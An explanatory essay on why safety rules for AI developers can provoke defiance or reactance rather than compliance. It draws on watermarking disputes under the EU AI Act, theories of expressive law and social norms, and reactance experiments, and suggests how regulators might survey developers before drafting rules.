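# When safety rules for AI developers provoke defiance instead of compliance

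## What defiance is and which AI rules could provoke it

Safety rules for artificial intelligence are laws and official orders that limit how companies and individuals build, test or release AI models, or that require them to disclose something about what they make. These rules work partly through penalties and partly through what people in the industry expect of one another. They can also backfire by provoking defiance, which means openly refusing to obey a rule and presenting the refusal as justified. A developer who feels controlled may publicly refuse to obey and win admirers for it. Several well-known disputes between AI companies and governments are not defiance, though they resemble it.

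A European rule drew opposite responses from two developers in August 2026. The European Union's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate text, images or sound to mark that output so that a machine can recognise it, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how to do so. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed the code and began to watermark Claude's output. A text watermark is a slight bias in the model's choice of words that software can detect but readers do not notice. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, was the only major developer of language models to stay out of the code, according to Koopman (2026) in *ChatGPT might follow Claude's watermark pledge*.

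Koopman quoted nobody who praised xAI. Praise from other developers would have given regulators reason to worry, but the anger went to the developer that complied. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, objected that no writing tool should give up any clarity to hide clues in the text. Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector*, thought the critics were right to be upset but should have blamed the Act itself. xAI, which was subject to the Act even though it had stayed out of the code, later changed its position. From 7 November the company, by then part of Musk's SpaceX, put an invisible watermark into the text that Grok models produce for business customers in every region, and gave the AI Act as its reason, according to IT之家's *xAI为Grok生成的文本添加隐形水印，响应欧盟AI法案* (2026).

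### Why people obey rules and why they resist them

The simplest reason to obey a rule is fear of a penalty. Compliance for this reason is called deterrence, as when a driver brakes before a speed camera and accelerates after it. An expressive effect is a change in behaviour caused by a law's message, apart from its penalties. For example, when a town bans smoking in its parks, some smokers stop smoking there even though no officer patrols them, because they take the ban as a sign that their neighbours disapprove.

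A social norm is a group's shared belief about what its members do and approve of. For example, people queue at a bakery even though no law requires it, because they see others queue and expect disapproval if they push in. Much of a law's expressive effect comes through such beliefs.

Three overlapping terms describe resistance. Reactance is the urge to restore a freedom that a person feels is threatened or has been taken away, as when a teenager becomes keener on a friend after their parents forbid the friendship. Control aversion is being less willing to do something when it is enforced than when it is voluntary. For example, an employee who used to stay late by choice leaves at five once her manager makes staying compulsory. Crowding out happens when a penalty, payment or command weakens a person's own motive to act well. A man who cleared snow from a shared path out of kindness may do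 it less willingly after the landlord starts to pay him. Someone whose motive has faded may simply stop caring, whereas someone experiencing reactance wants to push back.

A countervailing norm is a group's shared approval of breaking a rule, and it grows out of opposition to that rule. At a school that bans trainers, pupils may come to admire those who wear them, though nobody cared about shoes before the ban. Unlike reactance, which can occur in a single person, a countervailing norm requires a group. When a developer's refusal to comply wins admiration, other developers have a reason to copy it, so the regulator may lose more than one developer's compliance.

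Behaviour alone seldom shows which of these forces caused it. Anthropic marks Claude's text even in countries where EU law does not apply, and Euronews' *EU rules force Anthropic to expose AI writing worldwide* (2026) attributed the worldwide change to the European rule. Anthropic may have feared a penalty, because text crosses borders and a company cannot easily tell where it will end up. It may also have found a single system more convenient to run, or believed that marking is becoming normal practice. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced the same Act but took a narrower approach. Bonk's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (2026) reported that it would watermark text and code generated in the EU.

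### Six responses to a rule

A developer who dislikes a rule has more choices than to obey or to defy.

| Response | Does the developer obey? | Does it object in public? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing compliance | Yes | No | Changes its practice and accepts the rule as reasonable |
| Compliance under protest | Yes | Yes | Does what the rule requires and says that the rule is wrong |
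| Lawful opposition | Yes, while the rule stands | Usually | Lobbies, sues, or declines to join what is optional |
| Evasion | No | No | Avoids the rule by hidden or technical means without openly rejecting it |
| Leaving the market | The rule ceases to apply | Sometimes | Withdraws a product from the jurisdiction, or never offers it there |
| Defiance | No | Yes | Refuses openly and presents the refusal as justified |

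OpenAI moved from the top row of the table to the one below it within a month. At the start of June 2026, it agreed to let the US government review its models before release, under an executive order that left participation voluntary (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). On 26 June it restricted a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers whom the Trump administration had approved. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes the company as saying that such a process should not "become the long-term default". OpenAI did what the administration had requested, so its statement was not defiance, but its compliance should not be read as agreement either. A regulator who looks only at conduct will mistake companies that object to a rule for willing ones, and will be surprised when they oppose it in court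 or in the legislature.

People most often apply the label "defiance" to lawful opposition, especially when a company is loud about it. In July 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced that it would not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, complained of legal uncertainties for developers. But the code was voluntary, so Meta broke no duty by staying out, as Engadget's *Meta says it won't sign the EU's AI code of practice* points out. Mistral, a French developer, was among the companies that took a quieter route and asked the EU to postpone the AI Act by two years. The European Commission, the EU's executive, declined, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal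 uncertainty*. A year later both Meta and Mistral signed the EU's code on marking AI output, so Meta's 2025 refusal did not reflect a settled policy of rejecting European codes.

Opposition of this sort can also improve a rule. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, describes how open-source developers in California found places where draft safety bills did not fit the way they work, took the problems to lawmakers and secured changes. Such opposition can also bring a developer outside support. The closest thing to public praise for an AI company at odds with a government came in a lawful dispute. Noble and McSherry (2026), in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, explain that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, joined a court brief arguing that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully against Anthropic. The group was defending a company's legal rights,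 which is very different from praising a company for breaking a safety rule.

Evasion causes the opposite error. While it succeeds it looks like compliance, and once it is exposed the press may well call it defiance. Suppose a developer secretly splits one large training run into two so that each stays under a legal limit. The developer has disobeyed, but hiding this leaves the norm in place and may even confirm it, because people conceal what they expect others to condemn. Better detection is a sensible remedy for evasion but does little about defiance, which is open. Some conduct is hard to classify. SpaceXSI's *Output Watermarking*, the developer documentation for Grok, explains how a customer's administrators can opt out of the watermark. The company describes this option openly, and whether it evades the AI Act depends on what the Act requires of a provider whose customers turn the watermark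 off.

A developer that leaves a market ends its conflict with the rules there, because it no longer has a product for them to govern. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, use the term "regulatory flight" for organisations that choose not to develop a technology in regions with stricter rules. A company may also withdraw simply to obey a rule. In June 2026 Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline days after unveiling them, because a US directive barred foreign nationals from using them.

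In these episodes, none of these companies openly broke a binding rule and said it was right to do so. A programmer would be defying a ban on publishing a certain kind of model if, for example, she posted one for anyone to download the day the ban took effect, under her own name, and called the ban illegitimate. If her peers then celebrated her and posted their own, a countervailing norm would have begun to form.

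### Who the developers are

Frontier companies are the few firms that train the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They have lawyers, investors and large customers, and regulators can easily find them. They also watch one another. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia organised an open letter defending open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first. Coverage focused on their absence, and within days OpenAI and Google had signed (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*). Anthropic, which has released no open-weight model, still did not sign. The episode suggests that disapproval within the industry can change the public conduct of even very large firms, though not all of them.

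Researchers at these companies have their own reputations and consciences, and can change jobs. Their norms may be stricter than their employer's. The literature that Chappidi and Singh review includes cases of technology workers who campaigned to stop AI contracts they found objectionable, often military ones. The same independence could also lead staff to resist a safety rule that they must carry out but regard as pointless paperwork.

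Open-weight developers range from large companies to university groups and small start-ups. Many take their norms from open-source software, where sharing one's work is a virtue in itself. They also have a practical grievance. Slater observes that proposals for AI rules often assume a single company builds a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards. Developers who have published a model's parameters cannot recall them, so they may be unable to meet a duty to supervise later use.

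Hobbyists modify models that others have released and share the results, sometimes under pseudonyms. They have no compliance department and may never have heard of the rule. They probably care most about the opinion of other hobbyists, so a norm against compliance is easier to imagine among them than among companies with shareholders. This is an inference from their situation and does not rest on any survey of their beliefs.

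### The rules at issue

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. Because the threshold determines who is covered, people may dispute where it should be set, and developers may try to stay just below it.

A release restriction is a rule that forbids, delays or limits making a model available. It takes away something developers were free to do, and it is hardest on those whose whole purpose is to publish the model.

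A mandated evaluation is a legal duty to test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour and to record or publish the result. Such duties often accompany a safety framework, which is a developer's published plan for assessing and handling severe risks from its models.

The main laws in force in December 2026 are the EU's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), South Korea's AI Basic Act, and China's regulations on generative AI services and on labelling their output. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By October, those powers were facing their first trial, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement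 test over lab incidents* (2026). The US executive order of June 2026 provides for federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but developers can choose whether to take part.

### How little is known about developers' reactions

Almost no study has tested reactance in AI developers. Most of the evidence above is about how firms behave, as described by journalists and the firms themselves. A statement such as Kaplan's could be real indignation or a bargaining position, and the wording doesn't show which. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* combines compliance with the remark that text watermarking has "significant limitations", which could equally be an engineer's honest view or a lawyer's precaution.

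Chappidi and Singh come closest to direct evidence. They asked practitioners about AI projects that their organisations had dropped, or should have dropped, and received 28 usable responses describing 17 such cases. Technical difficulties contributed to 14 of the cases. Legal or regulatory concerns contributed to one, a tool for software engineers, and the respondent who described it had ticked every category of reason on offer. The researchers also examined 91 abandoned systems from a public database of AI incidents. Legal concerns played a part in 37 or 38 of these (the paper gives both counts), and many of those cases involved data protection or anti-discrimination law. Most of the 91 systems were already in use and under public criticism, so the law may matter more to a project once outsiders are watching it. The survey respondents volunteered through professional networks and were not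 a sample of frontier companies. More seriously, a count of abandoned projects would not include a developer who ignored a rule and carried on.

Research on reactance to AI has studied users rather than developers. In *Polite But Boring?*, a 2026 experiment, participants acted out choices such as ordering a salty meal against dietary advice. A chatbot commented in one of three styles, and the researchers measured how much reactance each style provoked. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines ChatGPT users' protest against losing a model they were attached to. The users in both studies had no investors, colleagues or careers to consider, so applying the findings to AI laboratories is only a hypothesis.

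## How a rule can change what developers expect of one another

A drafter who wants a rule to change norms among AI developers first has to find out what developers believe now, and hardly anyone has asked them. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) comes closest, but it covers only AI systems that might have experiences of their own. About 250 AI researchers rated proposals on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers meant agreement. On average, they agreed that developers should adopt safeguards now (0.79) and disagreed that governments should never regulate (−1.17). They were split on whether governments should regulate now, and their average of −0.09 was not statistically different from zero. People with these views could welcome a precaution and still resent a law that requires it. Public opinion would have been a poor guide to the researchers' views, since the public slightly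 agreed that developers should never build such systems (0.20), while the researchers clearly disagreed (−0.70).

Norms depend on what people believe about others, so researchers need to be asked what they think their colleagues believe as well as what they believe themselves. An engineer who privately favours safety testing may keep quiet if she thinks her colleagues consider it a waste of time. A rule can change that belief in at least four ways, each of which fails under different conditions.

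### Four routes from a rule to a norm

The simplest way a rule can change what people expect of one another is by helping them coordinate. McAdams (2000), in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, imagines two suspects whom a prosecutor will free if they give the same alibi. Any alibi will do, but the suspects cannot talk to each other. If one alibi stands out to both, each expects the other to choose it and so chooses it too. A solution that stands out like this is called a focal point, and a law can create one. Once the state announces that people drive on the right, each driver expects the others to do so, and keeping right becomes the safest choice even without fines for driving on the left.

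People whose interests partly conflict can still coordinate if they all want to avoid a clash. In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (McAdams and Nadler, 2003), volunteers played a game in which each player wanted the other to give way, but both did badly if neither did. Messages that carried no penalty tended to produce the outcome they highlighted, even when a random device chose them. A human speaker had more influence than the device only after winning the role on merit.

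A rule on marking AI output could work this way. Software that looks for watermarks is more useful if developers use compatible schemes, so if a regulator names one scheme, developers may adopt it without any threat. Delaying a release to run safety tests is different, because a developer who skips the delay may win customers whether or not its rivals wait. Knowing that they will wait gives it no reason to do the same, so the rule needs a penalty or some other deterrent. Coordination also fails when a rule puts too much of the burden on one side. For example, drivers would ignore a road's centre line if the state painted it so far over that a car could not fit in the narrower lane.

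McAdams's other theory, which he calls attitudinal, is that a new law is evidence that many people disapprove of what it forbids, because legislators tend to know what their constituents think. Someone who wants to be well thought of revises her guess about other people's opinions and changes her conduct. Suppose a legislature mandates evaluations after dozens of respected engineers have testified in favour. A developer who had assumed that his peers saw testing as red tape learns that he was wrong. But he learns nothing about his peers if he believes that a rival company lobbied for the law or that frightened voters demanded it. Heavy enforcement can also encourage violations by revealing how common they are. Nadler (2017), in *Expressive Law, Social Norms, and Social Groups*, cites the legal scholar Dan Kahan for the point that a crackdown on illegal copying may have this effect.

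In the 1990s, the American legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Lawrence Lessig wrote about social meaning, which is what an act leads others to think of the person who does it. Lessig gives the example of duelling, where a gentleman who refused a duel looked like a coward. Laws that barred duellists from public office gave him an honourable reason to refuse, because he could say he was keeping himself fit to serve. Similarly, a researcher at an AI company who asks to delay a launch may look timid or disloyal, but if the law requires an evaluation first, the same request looks like part of her job. This approach fails when people take pride in the conduct the law targets, as open-source developers do in publishing. A law that treats publication as reckless could make it look brave and start a countervailing norm.

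The last route is internalisation. A person has internalised a norm when she will follow it even if that leaves her somewhat worse off and nobody is watching. Robert Cooter, an economist of law, argued that people have a practical reason to internalise norms, because others prefer to deal with those who have done so, and that laws in line with existing norms help this happen. Engineers who have to test every model before release may come to think of an untested release as bad workmanship, and take that standard to their next employer. But too much legal pressure can prevent this. According to Nadler (2024), in *Expressive law and social norms*, people tend to change their attitudes to match their behaviour only if they see the behaviour as their own choice. If they attribute their compliance to the law instead, they keep their old opinions, and control aversion may then reduce even their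 compliance.

These theories are easy to apply after the event but harder to prove wrong. Posner, in *Richard McAdams' The Expressive Powers of Law*, complains that game-theoretic accounts of norms seem to explain too much. A drafter should therefore treat each route as a guess about a particular group of developers, and test it.

### How honour and stigma depend on the number who comply

Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, turned the idea of social approval into a mathematical model of people in general, which makes its assumptions easier to check. Applied to AI, it describes many developers who each decide whether to comply with a rule. The symbols below follow theirs, except for H and S:

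- v is how much a developer cares about acting well. It varies from one developer to another, and nobody can observe it directly.
- e is the weight that this concern carries for the act in question. It rises with the harm that compliance prevents, provided developers care about consequences.
- c is the cost of complying.
- y is the material incentive to comply, such as a fine avoided.
- μ is how much developers care about their reputation for acting well.
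- v* is the cutoff. Developers with a v above it comply, and the rest do not.
- H is the average v of those who comply, and measures the honour in complying.
- S is the average v of those who do not. The lower it is, the worse the stigma.

The central condition describes a developer exactly at the cutoff, for whom complying and refusing are equally attractive:

v\*e − c + y + μ(H − S) = 0

In words, conscience minus cost, plus the incentive and the gain in reputation, equals zero. Raising the fine y lowers the cutoff, so more developers comply. That changes who is in each group, and so changes H and S.

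In an invented example, ten developers have conscientiousness scores (v) of 10, 40, 44, 47, 49, 51, 53, 56, 60 and 90. H is the average score of those who comply, and S is the average of those who don't. If only the most conscientious developer complies, H is 90 and S is about 46, a gap of 44, and complying is admirable because it is rare. If everyone complies except the least conscientious, H is about 54 and S is 10. The gap is again 44, but the pressure now comes from the shame of being the only one to refuse. If the top five comply, H is 62 and S is 38, and the gap shrinks to 24 because neither choice reveals much about the developer who makes it.

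Bénabou and Tirole prove that the same pattern holds whenever most people have middling scores and few have extreme ones. Social pressure is weakest when complying and refusing are both common, so penalties should be highest then and can be lower when either is rare. Even a symbolic fine can change behaviour a good deal when nearly everyone complies, because each new complier makes refusal look worse. A penalty achieves less when few comply, because it takes away some of the honour of complying.

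Besley, Jensen and Persson's study of British local taxes from 1980 to 2009, which Bénabou and Tirole describe, offers some support for this idea. About 97% of people paid at the start. In 1990 the government introduced an unpopular poll tax, and evasion rose to about 15%. The government abandoned the tax in 1993, yet evasion was still above its old level in 2009. The study covered households rather than technology firms, but it suggests that a rule people resent can weaken compliance for years after its repeal.

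### When to soften a rule and when to toughen it

A penalty can also reveal what the regulator knows. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, the people under the rule lack information that the regulator has, and they treat the size of the penalty as a clue to it. The best penalty then depends on what they are trying to work out.

Suppose the regulator knows better than developers do how willing their peers are to take precautions. If it sets a heavy fine, developers may conclude that compliance is poor, and refusing becomes less shameful. A light fine suggests that nearly everyone complies anyway. Developers can believe this, because a regulator who knew that compliance was poor would lose more by setting a light fine. The law should therefore be softer than it would be if developers knew what the regulator knows.

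When developers are unsure how much harm an untested model could do, a heavy fine suggests to them that the harm is serious, while a light one suggests that the rule is a formality. Because a heavy fine makes developers who care about consequences more willing to comply, the law should be tougher in this case.

Both results apply only when penalties are costly to impose, since a regulator with a free and effective penalty doesn't need to send messages. A light fine can signal goodwill only where compliance is already normal. No fine can persuade people that their peers are watching them closely, because every regulator would like them to believe that.

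In AI, the weakest assumption is that the regulator knows more than developers. A frontier company probably understands the dangers of its own model better than any official, so it may learn little from a heavy fine, though a hobbyist might learn a lot. But a regulator who collects confidential reports from many companies could well know more than any of them about how many comply. Drafters also cannot control whether developers take a large fine for skipping evaluations as evidence of danger or as an insult to their good faith. Publishing the evidence of harm separately makes the first interpretation more likely.

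The model also leaves out defiance. It assumes that people admire those who comply. If a group of developers admires those who refuse, the reputation term in the condition becomes negative, and a penalty has to offset that term before it can have any other effect.

Two laboratory experiments that Bénabou and Tirole review fit their account. Tyran and Feld (2006) had players contribute to a common fund, with a penalty too small to deter free-riding. The penalty had no effect when the experimenters imposed it, but contributions rose significantly when the players voted for it, largely because the vote led them to expect more from one another. Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele (2013) tested substantial penalties in a game where pairs of players depended on each other's effort. When a third party who had seen the players' earlier behaviour chose the penalty, those who had worked hard became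 pessimistic about their partners and worked less.

### Evidence that laws change perceived norms

To separate a law's message from its penalty, researchers need to compare two acts that are almost identical except that one is legal and the other is not. Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2021), in *Law and Norms*, did this using legal thresholds. They asked 1,248 people in Britain, in one student sample and two general population samples, to judge short stories about someone who knowingly stayed just inside a legal limit or went just past it. Each person saw only one version of each story. They rated the behavior on a four-point scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to +1 (very appropriate), with points about 0.67 apart.

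| Law | Acts compared | Drop in approval, across samples |
|---|---|---|
| Age of consent | Partner one month over or under 16 | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| Sale of alcohol | Customer one month over or under 18 | 0.86 to 1.10 |
| Undeclared cash at customs | €100 under or over the limit | 0.86 to 0.97 |
| Drink driving | Blood alcohol of 0.079% or 0.081% | 0.38 to 0.61 |
| Speeding | 69 or 71 miles per hour | 0.27 to 0.78 |

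For the top three laws in the table, approval fell by more than a full step on the scale between nearly identical acts on either side of the legal threshold. Further tests with thresholds unrelated to the law found no such drops. The published version, *Law and Norms* (Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger, 2023), covers 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China and confirms that laws can change norms.

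The researchers suggest that people think less of someone who knowingly crosses a legal line because he has shown that he will risk a penalty for a small gain. They found suggestive evidence that the effect is weaker where crossing may be accidental or hard to detect, as with speeding. This implies that a numerical limit, such as a compute threshold, can acquire moral weight if developers who cross it do so deliberately and visibly. However, the experiment measured judgements rather than conduct, and the participants were ordinary people with no stake in the line. Engineers who consider a number arbitrary might think no less of a colleague who exceeds it.

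Field studies look at real behaviour but cannot isolate a law's effect so cleanly. Patricia Funk found that turnout fell when four Swiss cantons abolished the legal duty to vote, although the fine had mostly been under a dollar. Lane and colleagues cite her work but note that she did not measure norms. Galbiati and colleagues did measure them in a study of Britain's Covid-19 lockdown. As Bénabou and Tirole report, the study found that many more people believed that most others approved of social distancing once the measures came in. That change in belief, rather than the weakly enforced measures, was associated with a significant fall in people's movements. But a pandemic also brings alarming news every day, and Lane and colleagues warn that publicity around a new law may change norms by itself. The effect of an AI rule adopted after a frightening incident would be equally hard to isolate.

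### Whose approval counts

A law may show what most people approve of, but developers seldom care about most people's approval. Nadler argues that people look to the groups they identify with. In a Turkish study she cites, the belief that "people who are important to me" approve of seatbelts predicted who wore one, while the belief that seatbelts save lives did not. Bénabou and Tirole summarise Chen's (2016) study of British Army discipline in the First World War, which found that executing deserters did far less to discourage absence among Irish soldiers, who identified less with the army, and may even have increased it.

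Nadler contrasts smoking laws with gun laws. American smoking laws gained acceptance as evidence grew that smoke harms bystanders. But many people for whom hunting is part of family life took gun laws as an attack on who they are, and gun sales have jumped when buyers expected new restrictions. Open-weight developers could react the same way to a restriction on releasing models, while a frontier company that sells access to its models has less of its identity at stake. Nadler did not study AI developers, so this comparison is an inference from other groups.

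Lawmakers can sometimes reduce resistance to a rule by leaving out the moral argument for it. Voters in many American cities resisted taxes on sugary drinks because they disliked officials telling them what to drink. In 2016 the mayor of Philadelphia avoided talk of obesity and proposed a soda tax to pay for preschool places, parks and libraries. The council passed it, though at half the proposed rate and with diet drinks included. An AI rule might likewise win more acceptance if it is presented as a way to share information about failures rather than as a verdict on irresponsible developers. But a rule with no moral message cannot do much to change moral opinion.

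Frederick Schauer, a legal philosopher, doubts that such messages matter much. He holds that people generally do what they want or think right unless something forces them to do otherwise. Nadler concedes this for strong convictions. A parent who believes that a vaccine is dangerous, for example, will comply only under threat of a sanction. But she observes that much of law concerns matters on which people have no firm opinion and simply want to do things properly. A single AI bill can include both kinds of matter, since a programmer may feel strongly about publishing models but have no opinion about the format of an incident report.

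*Gentle Nudges vs. Hard Shoves* (Kahan, 2000) examines the norms of the officials who enforce laws. If a law condemns an act much more harshly than police, prosecutors and jurors do, they find reasons not to apply it, and the old norm survives. If the law is only a little harsher than they are, they apply it, the act becomes less respectable, and legislators can raise the penalty later. Officials who would hesitate to pull a popular model from the market over a late report might readily impose a modest fine. This conflicts with the case for a tough law where developers underestimate a danger, because a severe penalty that officials never use is unlikely to convince anyone that the danger is real.

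### What to ask developers before drafting

Lane and colleagues measured norms in two ways that a regulator could borrow. In one, respondents rate an act and earn a bonus for picking the most common rating, so they have a reason to report what they think others think. But they may simply use the law to coordinate their answers. In the other, one group gives its own opinions and a second group earns a bonus for guessing the first group's most common answer. This method suits a regulator better because comparing the two groups' answers shows whether developers misjudge one another.

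The survey should treat staff at frontier companies, open-weight developers and hobbyists as separate groups, and ask each about people who do the same kind of work. It should approach individuals anonymously, since a company's official reply may be a bargaining position. A small bonus may not interest well-paid engineers, so a donation to a charity of their choice might work better. The main questions are these:

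1. How many of your peers already do what the rule would require? If nearly all do, publicity and a light penalty may be enough. If about half do, the penalty matters most.
2. Do you approve of it, and do you think your peers do? If most approve but believe that others do not, publishing the result could itself change behaviour. Saudi men in an experiment that Bénabou and Tirole cite underestimated how many of their acquaintances approved of wives working outside the home. After learning the true figure, more of them let their own wives do so.
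3. If everyone else complied, would you gain by not complying? Where the answer is yes, a focal point will not hold without a penalty.
4. Do you doubt that the harm is real, or that others will do their part? Doubt about the harm favours a tougher rule, and doubt about others a softer one.
5. Whose opinion of your work matters to you? Those are the people who should help to draft and explain the rule.
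6. What would your peers think of someone who openly refused?

Respondents may be guarded if asked the last question directly, so a story would work better. They could read about a programmer who publishes a powerful model under her own name, and a randomly chosen half would also read that a new law forbids it. If that half is more likely than the other to expect her peers to think less of her, the rule can build on an existing norm. If that half is more likely to expect her peers to admire her, the rule as drafted risks creating an opposing norm.

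Before the survey begins, the regulator should promise to publish the results, whatever they are. Bénabou and Tirole show that even a well-meaning authority is tempted to release good news about other people's behaviour and withhold bad news, and that people who understand this assume silence means the news is bad.

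## When a rule feels like a threat to freedom

Developers may resent a rule even when they share its aim, so a drafter should check the text for features that tend to provoke reactance, as well as ask developers what they think. Almost all the evidence about those features comes from members of the public, many of them students. A few studies cover managers of small organisations, and none covers AI developers.

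### How reactance works

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed reactance theory in 1966. In *Don't Tread on Me*, Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026) divide reactance into four steps. A person has a freedom, something threatens it or takes it away, the person feels an urge to restore it, and the person acts on that urge.

A person has a freedom in this sense only if she knows about it and feels able to use it. A student who could never afford a giant training run loses nothing she thought she had when a law restricts such runs, but a hobbyist who publishes a modified model every month would immediately feel the loss if publishing were banned. Reactance grows with the importance of the freedom and the severity of the threat. In theory, it is also stronger when nothing else would meet the same need, although few studies have tested this. If the theory is right, open-weight developers have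 another reason to resent a release restriction more than companies that can sell access instead. People can also feel reactance on behalf of others, so developers exempt from a rule may still oppose it.

People try to restore a freedom in several ways. They may do the forbidden thing. When the American drinking age rose from 18 to 21, college students below the new limit drank more. They may also encourage others to do it, turn against whoever restricted them, or come to want the forbidden thing more. A developer who resents a release restriction could post a model, applaud someone else who posts one, or ridicule the regulator. A regulator who counts violations will see only the posted models and miss the applause, which could grow into a norm against the rule.

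*Rebels for a Reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025) treats reactance as the pursuit of a goal, usually autonomy. It assumes that the mind links each action to the goals it serves, and that these links share a limited amount of strength. An action that serves two goals therefore seems less effective for each, while one that serves one goal and damages another seems more effective for the goal it serves. The paper's example is chocolate chip ice cream, which seems better for enjoyment the worse it seems for a diet. In the same way, banning an act makes it harmful to the goal of obeying the law, so it seems like a better way to assert one's independence.

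If reactance serves a goal, offering people another way to reach that goal should weaken the reactance. In an experiment that Schumpe and Leander describe, environmental activists watched a video of a group that blocked a construction site and clashed with police. Those who also watched a video of peaceful demonstrations and talks with policymakers thought the violent group less useful to the cause and were less inclined to join it. The experimenters did not measure reactance, so the result is better evidence for offering alternatives than for the idea that reactance serves a goal. Someone drafting a release restriction could ask what developers gain from publishing, such as credit or outside testing, and help them get it by other means. This would not satisfy a developer whose goal is to publish without anyone's permission.

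### How much wording matters

In most experiments on reactance, people read a message that uses either controlling words such as "must" or softer ones such as "perhaps". Researchers then measure their anger and hostile thoughts. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2026) pools 146 results from 33 studies and finds a correlation of .20 between threatening language and reactance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

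A correlation of .20 is small but real. Wording would account for about 4% of the variation in reactance between people. If one reader of each version were to meet at random, the reader of the threatening version would be the more reactant about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if wording made no difference. (This assumes two groups of equal size and a bell-shaped spread of scores.)

Threatening language probably affects persuasion less than it affects anger. It correlated with anger at .21, and anger correlated with persuasion at −.23. If wording affects persuasion only through anger, its effect is the product of the two, about −.05, which a regulator would hardly notice in the average reader. But an average can hide a few strong reactions, and one developer who posts a dangerous model in anger may matter more than many who only complain.

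*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies of health messages, with 10,658 participants in total. The findings generally fitted the theory but varied widely between studies, partly with the participants' age and gender and the type of sample. An average from health campaigns may therefore be a poor guide to how software engineers react. Both meta-analyses also concern persuasive messages to individuals, which differ greatly from a law that binds a firm.

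Older work offers some evidence about behavior. In *Reactance and Norm Appeal in Anti-Littering Messages*, Reich and Robertson (1979) tested messages on 390 children at the snack counters of public swimming pools. Children littered more after an explicit command not to litter than after an appeal to social norms.

A statute almost always has to say "must", but the guidance, speeches and letters that accompany it can use a gentler tone. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a study of two anti-drug advertisements for adolescents, one with the line "It's your health, your body, your brain" and the other with "Only complete idiots would do drugs". Adolescents who saw the first reported weaker intentions to use cannabis than those who saw the second. A minister who calls open-weight developers reckless when announcing a testing rule is closer in tone to the second advertisement, even if the rule itself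 is moderate.

Prohibitions may also provoke more reactance than positive duties that require the same conduct. In one of five British experiments, 71 people imagined a doctor advising them on internet use. Some read that they should spend less than 45 hours a week online, and others that they should not spend more than 45. On a seven-point scale, reactance averaged 3.63 for the positive advice and 4.37 for the prohibition. Later experiments suggested that people find prohibitions less fair and reasonable.

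This evidence is weaker than the number of experiments implies. Most participants were students, and none faced a real rule. In one experiment, people named something they should not do and then imagined a doctor telling them to do it, which would annoy most people anyway. In the largest experiment, with 247 people, the difference appeared only among those who had not first written about a value they cared about. Still, "test every covered model before release" and "do not release an untested model" require the same thing, so a drafter loses little by choosing the positive version if it is equally enforceable, though a permanent ban on releasing some kind of model has no positive equivalent.

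### How the public reacted to real and proposed rules

On 1 January 1972, Dade County, Florida, which includes Miami, banned the sale, possession and use of detergents containing phosphates. In *Antipollution Measures and Psychological Reactance Theory*, Mazis (1975) used the ban to study reactance outside the laboratory. Seven to nine weeks after it took effect, his interviewers questioned 76 women in Miami and 45 in Tampa, a Florida city without a ban. The Miami women rated phosphate detergents higher than the Tampa women did on all seven qualities in the survey, including whiteness and stain removal. They also agreed less that government should play an important role in protecting water from pollution, so resentment of one rule may have spread to environmental policy in general.

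Mazis had no interviews from before the ban, so the two cities may already have differed. His comparison within Miami is more convincing. One manufacturer quickly removed the phosphates from all its detergents, so 23 of the women could keep buying the brand they knew, while another 44 had to switch. Every woman was using a new product, but those who had switched brands rated theirs as less effective, and 71% of them thought phosphate-free washing cost more, compared with 30% of the others. Both groups rated the old phosphate detergents about equally, so the women who had to switch seem to have directed their resentment at the substitute. This suggests letting AI developers keep the tests and report formats they already use wherever these are good enough.

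Some Miami households smuggled detergent in from neighbouring counties or had stocked up before the ban. Smuggling counts as evasion here because smugglers hide what they do, though Mazis described these households as defying the law.

Two German surveys asked about measures that would restrict people's daily lives much more. Schmelz (2021), in *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*, surveyed 4,799 people towards the end of the first lockdown. Control aversion was common for vaccination and a contact-tracing app but rare for masks. It was less common among people who trusted the government and those who had grown up in East Germany.

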